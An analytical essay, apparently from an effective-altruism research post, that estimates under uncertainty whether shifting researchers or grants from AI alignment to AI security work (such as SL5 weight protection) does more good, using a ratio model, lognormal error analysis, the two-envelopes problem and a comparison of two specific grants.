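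This is mainly an argument against the highest levels of protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself requires that only rational actors have destabilizing AI, which means keeping the weights away from terrorists and criminals. It also lists verification as another source of stability. The corresponding problem on Chaver's shortlist is checking how others use computing hardware, which could reassure a rival about a data centre without letting it copy the model inside.

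## How uncertain inputs change the conclusion

When someone moves from alignment to security, alignment loses V_A/A^η and security gains c × V_S/S^η. Dividing the gain by the loss gives a single number:

R = (V_S/V_A) × (A/S)^η × c

Moving resources from alignment to security does more good than harm when R is above 1. A donor choosing where to send a dollar should also multiply R by (1 − d), the share of the dollar that adds to security work. The conversion factor still applies to money, because a grant to a small field mostly pays for people who are new to it.

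All of these inputs are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the errors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln R = ln(V_S/V_A) + η ln(A/S) + ln c

If the errors are independent, the variance of ln R is the sum of the variances of the three terms. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how widely the possible values spread.)

### A worked case

In this example, one alignment researcher is thinking of moving to AI security, and η = 1. The inputs below are illustrative, though each has some basis. The headcount ratio draws on counts that apply similar rules to both fields, the value ratio on the ways the two problems might be related, and the conversion factor on the time it takes to retrain. Each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

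| Input | Median | 90% range | Variance of the logarithm | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value ratio (V_S/V_A) | 1 | 0.1–10 | 1.96 | 69% |
| Headcount ratio (A/S) | 4 | 1–16 | 0.71 | 25% |
| Conversion factor (c) | 0.5 | 0.25–1 | 0.18 | 6% |
| R | 2 | 0.12–32 | 2.85 | 100% |

The calculation treats each input as lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so a range of tenfold either way implies a standard deviation of ln 10 ÷ 1.645, or 1.40, and a variance of 1.96. The three variances add up to 2.85, so ln R has a standard deviation of 1.69. The median of ln R is ln 2, or 0.69, which is 0.41 standard deviations above the break-even point of zero, so the chance that R exceeds 1 is about 66%.

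Someone who used the familiar headcount ratio of 12, ignored conversion and treated only the value ratio as uncertain would get a 96% chance. Most of the difference comes from the medians. Lowering the headcount ratio from 12 to 4 reduces the chance to 84%, and lowering c from 1 to 0.5 reduces it further to 69%. Treating both numbers as uncertain reduces it by only three more points.

A perfect headcount wouldn't help much. If it confirmed the ratio of 4, the chance would rise from 66% to 68%. If it showed a ratio of 12, the chance would be 89%, still below the naive figure. Learning the value ratio would help far more. With the other two inputs as uncertain as before, the chance would be 97% if security's value weight were three times alignment's, and 33% if it were a third of alignment's.

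### How wide the value range should be

A range of tenfold either way may be too narrow. Kwa's argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* puts each problem's tractability within a factor of ten of a baseline, but the value ratio compares two problems. If each problem's tractability has an independent 90% range of tenfold either way, the 90% range for the ratio of the two is about 26-fold either way. The chance that R exceeds 1 then drops to 62%, even without counting uncertainty about importance.

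Separate ranges for importance and tractability would overstate the uncertainty. A commenter on Kwa's post suggests that people tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved. Defining a problem more narrowly makes it look more tractable and less important, but doesn't change the good done per dollar. Errors of this kind cancel when the two factors are multiplied, so estimating the value weight directly is safer.

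Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* explains why a value weight could be much lower than it looks. A middling chance of success may be an average of two possibilities, that success is almost impossible or that it is very easy, and extra work changes little in either case. Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of success, and 1% more staff always improves the odds by the same proportion. If the 20% averages an 80% credence that the chance is 1% and a 20% credence that it is 96%, more staff do about a tenth as much good as they would if the chance were known to be 20%. These figures are invented, and Forethought judges the effect in its own case to be real but modest. The same kind of uncertainty could lower V_S, if state hackers either can get past any defence or are already close to being shut out.

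Giving the current split of staff as much weight as one's own judgement, as in the earlier example, lowers the median value ratio from 1 to 0.5. R then has a median of 1, so the move is as likely to hurt as to help.

### Curvature and displacement

Varying η changes how much the headcount matters. The value ratio in this table is for the two fields at equal size, which is necessary when η isn't 1.

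| Curvature (η) | Median R | Chance that R exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 66% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 76% |
| 2 | 8 | 82% |

At η = 0, the headcount has no effect, and the loss of productivity from changing fields makes the move unlikely to be worthwhile. A higher η raises the median estimate but also magnifies the effect of errors in the headcount, so the chance that the move is worthwhile rises slowly. Someone who thinks η is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 1.5 should put that chance at about 64%.

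For money, the kind of work matters more than the curvature. If η is 1 and an alignment dollar displaces nothing, spending on research toward SL5 (d = 0.2, the invented rate used earlier) gives a median R of 1.6 and a 61% chance that security is the better use of the dollar. For routine defence (d = 0.9), the chance is 17%. If the choice is instead between SL5 research and alignment work that a company would mostly have paid for anyway (d = 0.9 for alignment), median R is 16 and security's chance rises to 95%.

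The logarithms are also undefined if d is 1 or more, because 1 − d is then zero or negative. When d is close to 1, a small error in d causes a very large proportional error in 1 − d. A donor who can't tell whether d is 0.8 or 0.95 is uncertain about the grant's value by a factor of four.

### The two-envelopes problem

Comparing the fields by the mean of R, rather than by the probability that R exceeds 1, gives contradictory results. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(variance/2), which is about 4.15 here. The mean of R is therefore about 8.3, which seems to favor security strongly, but the mean of 1/R, which is alignment's advantage over security, is about 2.1, which seems to favor alignment.

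The arithmetic is correct, but uncertainty alone can produce a high average. *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* explains that the average of an uncertain quantity's inverse is larger than the inverse of its average, and that for a lognormal quantity the gap grows with the variance. Widening the value range from tenfold to 26-fold raises the mean of R from 8.3 to 22 and the mean of 1/R from 2.1 to 5.5, without any new evidence in favour of either field. Even with the tenfold range, half of the 8.3 comes from the 5% of possibilities in which R is above 34.

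Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick envelope A. Envelope B must contain either double or half as much, so it seems to contain 1.25 times as much on average, and you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, shows that switching whenever the average of B/A exceeds 1 is an invalid rule. One should instead compare the average of B with the average of A, which are both $75 if the envelopes contain $50 and $100. The ratio misleads because it uses the amount in A as a unit, and that unit is $50 when B contains twice as much but $100 when B contains half as much.

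Uncertainty about values can cause the same problem. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* describes a choice between helping two elephants and helping one human, with a 50% chance that all animals count equally and a 50% chance that they count by brain size. Either option comes out 1.25 times as good as the other, depending on which one is used as the unit.

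The solution is to measure both options in a unit that doesn't depend on which possibility is true. Suppose the next security worker is equally likely to be worth four times as much as the next alignment worker or a quarter as much. The table shows three ways this could happen. Its values are invented, and they give the number of millionths each worker would take off the chance of a catastrophe. Each cell lists the security worker's value first and the alignment worker's second.

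| What is uncertain | If security is worth more | If alignment is worth more | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only security's value | 4 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 | 2.1 and 1 |
| Only alignment's value | 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 2.1 |
| Both values | 2 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 | 1.25 and 1.25 |

The ratios are the same in every row, but security is the better choice in one, alignment is better in another, and the two tie in the third. Ackermans proves that an option can serve as the unit if, among other conditions, its expected value is the same in every scenario. An alignment worker meets that condition only in the row where security's value alone is uncertain.

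In the worked case, even with a common unit, there are three possible answers, depending on where the uncertainty lies. If it all concerns security, the next worker does 8.3 times as much good there on average as in alignment. The figure is 2 if the variance splits evenly between independent estimates for the two fields, and 0.48 if it all concerns alignment. Alignment could therefore have the higher expected return even though the median favours security, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and very uncertain returns are more likely to be very high. But that would require about 74% of the variance to come from alignment, which is more than the value ratio contributes in total.

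In practice, it can be hard to avoid choosing a unit. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* discusses Karnofsky's example, in which there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they don't count at all. With humans as the unit, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, but with chickens as the unit, a human is worth either 100 chickens or infinitely many, so the average is infinite. The post recommends human welfare as the fixed unit because people know the value of their own experiences directly.

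For AI safety, a reduction in the chance of a specified catastrophe can play that role, since it is worth the same no matter who achieves it. This works less well if misalignment and theft would lead to different disasters, such as extinction and a lasting dictatorship, because the donor then has to compare how bad they are. The same post acknowledges that some values have no fixed exchange rate. It suggests doing the calculation separately in each unit and then settling the disagreement another way, for example with a moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which more credible views get more delegates.

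Dollars can also serve as a unit when the donor has a fixed sum to give. A commenter on *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* compares a charity that buys bednets for $1 each with one whose nets will cost either $0.50 or $1.50. A donation of $100 buys 100 nets from the first and an average of 133 from the second, although nets from both cost $1 on average. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives a more extreme example, a $10,000 project equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, or one for every $100, but averaging the cost per life across the three cases gives nearly $3,400. A donor comparing security grants should therefore average the good each grant might do before dividing by its price.

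### Errors that point the same way

The 2025 post on back-of-the-envelope estimates that warned against pairing a broad problem with a narrow headcount also argues that calculations like this one can easily restate the estimator's opinion in numbers without adding independent evidence. Its author sometimes trusts such calculations less than intuition.

With η = 1 in the formula, an enthusiast for security might choose a value ratio of 3, a headcount ratio of 9 and a conversion factor of 0.8, which give an R of about 22. A sceptic might choose 1/3, 2 and 0.3, which give 0.2. These results differ by a factor of more than 100, though all the inputs are within the ranges in the worked case. The post therefore advises people to ask which worldviews would push several inputs in the same direction, as well as varying the inputs at random.

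Some worldviews move the value ratio and the headcount ratio in opposite directions. For example, someone who expects today's alignment research to carry over to superintelligent systems should raise both V_A and A, which lowers the value ratio and raises the headcount ratio. The chance that R exceeds 1 is 70% if the logarithms of the two ratios have a correlation of −0.5, and 64% if the correlation is +0.5. The mean of R changes much more, from 4.6 to 15, which is another reason not to rely on it.

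The post describes another way to inflate an estimate, often by accident. Someone might redefine a problem to include neighbouring problems that are a thousand times as important and almost impossible to solve. If they then assume tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100, the problem looks ten times as promising, even though any new money would go to the same project as before. An advocate could do this by redefining "protecting model weights" as "preventing all government abuse of AI". The author also thinks no amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. A value weight for either field should therefore cover only the harm that more work in that field could prevent.

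According to the post, these estimates work best for narrow, similar problems that people can picture solving, such as malaria and diabetes. It recommends simple models because each added factor can introduce bias, and warns that uncertainty about whether a model is right can be much larger than the uncertainty within it. For example, R can't represent the possibility that stronger security does harm, such as by encouraging a race, because a ratio of positive numbers is always positive. A 10% chance that more security work is harmful would lower the 66% to about 59%, and the chance of harm may be higher than 10%. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, thought almost all the interventions he examined in this area were as likely to do harm as good.

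The post recommends checking the result with a very different method, one that starts from quantities people can judge reasonably well. In a comment, the author sketches such a check for technical AI safety. The author supposes that about 400 new people double the field and achieve as much in a year as the existing field does, or perhaps half as much, and then asks how much one would pay for that.

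A donor could try the same for security. According to Thiergart's MATS profile, her team has written the first SL5 standard, is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, and has brought together more than 100 security specialists. If the donor would pay $20 million for another set of results like these and producing them would cost $10 million (both figures are invented), the work is worth funding whatever the headcount. To choose between the fields, the donor would still need similar figures for alignment.

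### Comparing two grants

Comparing specific grants is a more direct check. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $615,000 to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for zero-knowledge proofs for secure AI audits. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove to an auditor that the model now serving customers is the one the auditor approved, without providing a copy of the weights.

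For alignment, University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes a two-year, $412,500 grant from the same funder, under its new name, to make AI agents safer and more reliable. Using invented displacement rates and chances of success, we can calculate how much more good the security project would have to do, if it succeeded, to match the alignment project per dollar.

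| Consideration | Security | Alignment | Good required from security relative to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $615,000 | $412,500 | 1.5 times |
| Also allowing for displacement | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | 0.93 times |
| Also allowing for the chance that developers use the result | 10% | 30% | 2.8 times |

With these figures, the security grant is better if a practical way to audit models without exposing their weights would reduce risk at least 2.8 times as much as a practical way to make agents more reliable. This is hard to judge, but a specialist could have an informed opinion. One argument for a high ratio is that such audits might make an international agreement enforceable. A specialist who thought the two results equally valuable would prefer the alignment grant by a factor of 2.8. With the same displacement rates and the worked case's median inputs, the formula puts security ahead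 by a factor of 3.2.

With a disagreement this large, the donor should recheck the assumptions. The formula compares typical work in each field, whereas the grant comparison assumes that the audit project has a poor chance of adoption. The donor can check that assumption by asking whether the proofs would run fast enough on a frontier model, and whether any developer or regulator has agreed to try them. If both projects had a 30% chance of adoption, the required ratio would fall back to 0.93.

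One pair of grants isn't enough to rank two fields, especially since the funder has already approved both. A donor needs to compare projects that still lack money. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites applications for AI security technologies, with typical grants of $10,000 to more than $300,000. Even a donor with a modest budget could find several candidates there to compare with alignment proposals of similar size.

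### How large a move the uncertainty allows

The consequences of an error depend on how many people act on it. Suppose alignment has 400 people and security has 100, the same ratio of 4 as in the worked case, and each person who moves does half as much work as a specialist. The table shows the net gain under logarithmic returns for three equally likely pairs of value weights. The weights are invented, but they use a common unit, so the results can be averaged.

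| People moved | V_S = 200, V_A = 50 | V_S = 100, V_A = 100 | V_S = 50, V_A = 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +8.5 | +2.3 | −2.6 | +2.7 |
| 50 | +38 | +9 | −16 | +10 |
| 100 | +67 | +12 | −37 | +14 |
| 200 | +104 | 0 | −104 | 0 |
| 300 | +114 | −47 | −231 | −55 |

Moving 100 people maximizes the average gain, just as it would if the weights were certain to be equal. But moving 50 brings about three quarters of that gain and, in the worst case, loses less than half as much as moving 100. Moving fewer people at first also leaves time to learn from their work, which after a year or two would show what c is and whether security has enough experienced people to supervise more newcomers. Alignment researchers who have spent those years on security can't simply pick up where they left off, so a cautious planner would start with a few dozen at most.

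These inputs give little reason to move hundreds of people. If 200 people move, security's gain equals alignment's loss when the two fields are weighted equally. If 300 move, the result is net harm unless security is weighted well above alignment. The earlier target of 275 movers depended on a headcount ratio of 12 and a conversion factor of 1.

An individual can often make a better estimate than the general one, because she knows more about herself than about the average mover. If she has built the systems that serve AI models to users and expects her conversion, c, to be 0.8, her median R is 3.2 and the chance that moving does good is 76%. If she has spent ten years on the mathematics of goals and expects a c of 0.1, the chance is 29%. Conversion accounts for only 6% of the variance in the worked case because its range there is narrow, but it can vary much more between people.

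The case for funding the next few security hires also holds up fairly well. If they come from industry with a c of 1, and d is 0.2, the money has about a 76% chance of doing more good than it would in alignment. The sums are small for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, whose technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. One per cent of that would pay five security specialists $300,000 each for a year, which would hardly change the marginal return in a field of 100. Twenty per cent would pay for 100 specialists. Even if that many qualified people were available, hiring them would double the field and halve the return on the next hire.

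R is little help in judging the largest proposals for security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach RAND's highest level of protection. This would multiply the field's resources many times over, so its value depends on the total cost and on how much theft it would prevent. The return on the next worker is little help in estimating either. According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 task force builds prototypes where existing technology falls short. Smaller projects like this could show what the full programme would cost, and how much it would slow AI developers down, before a government commits to it.
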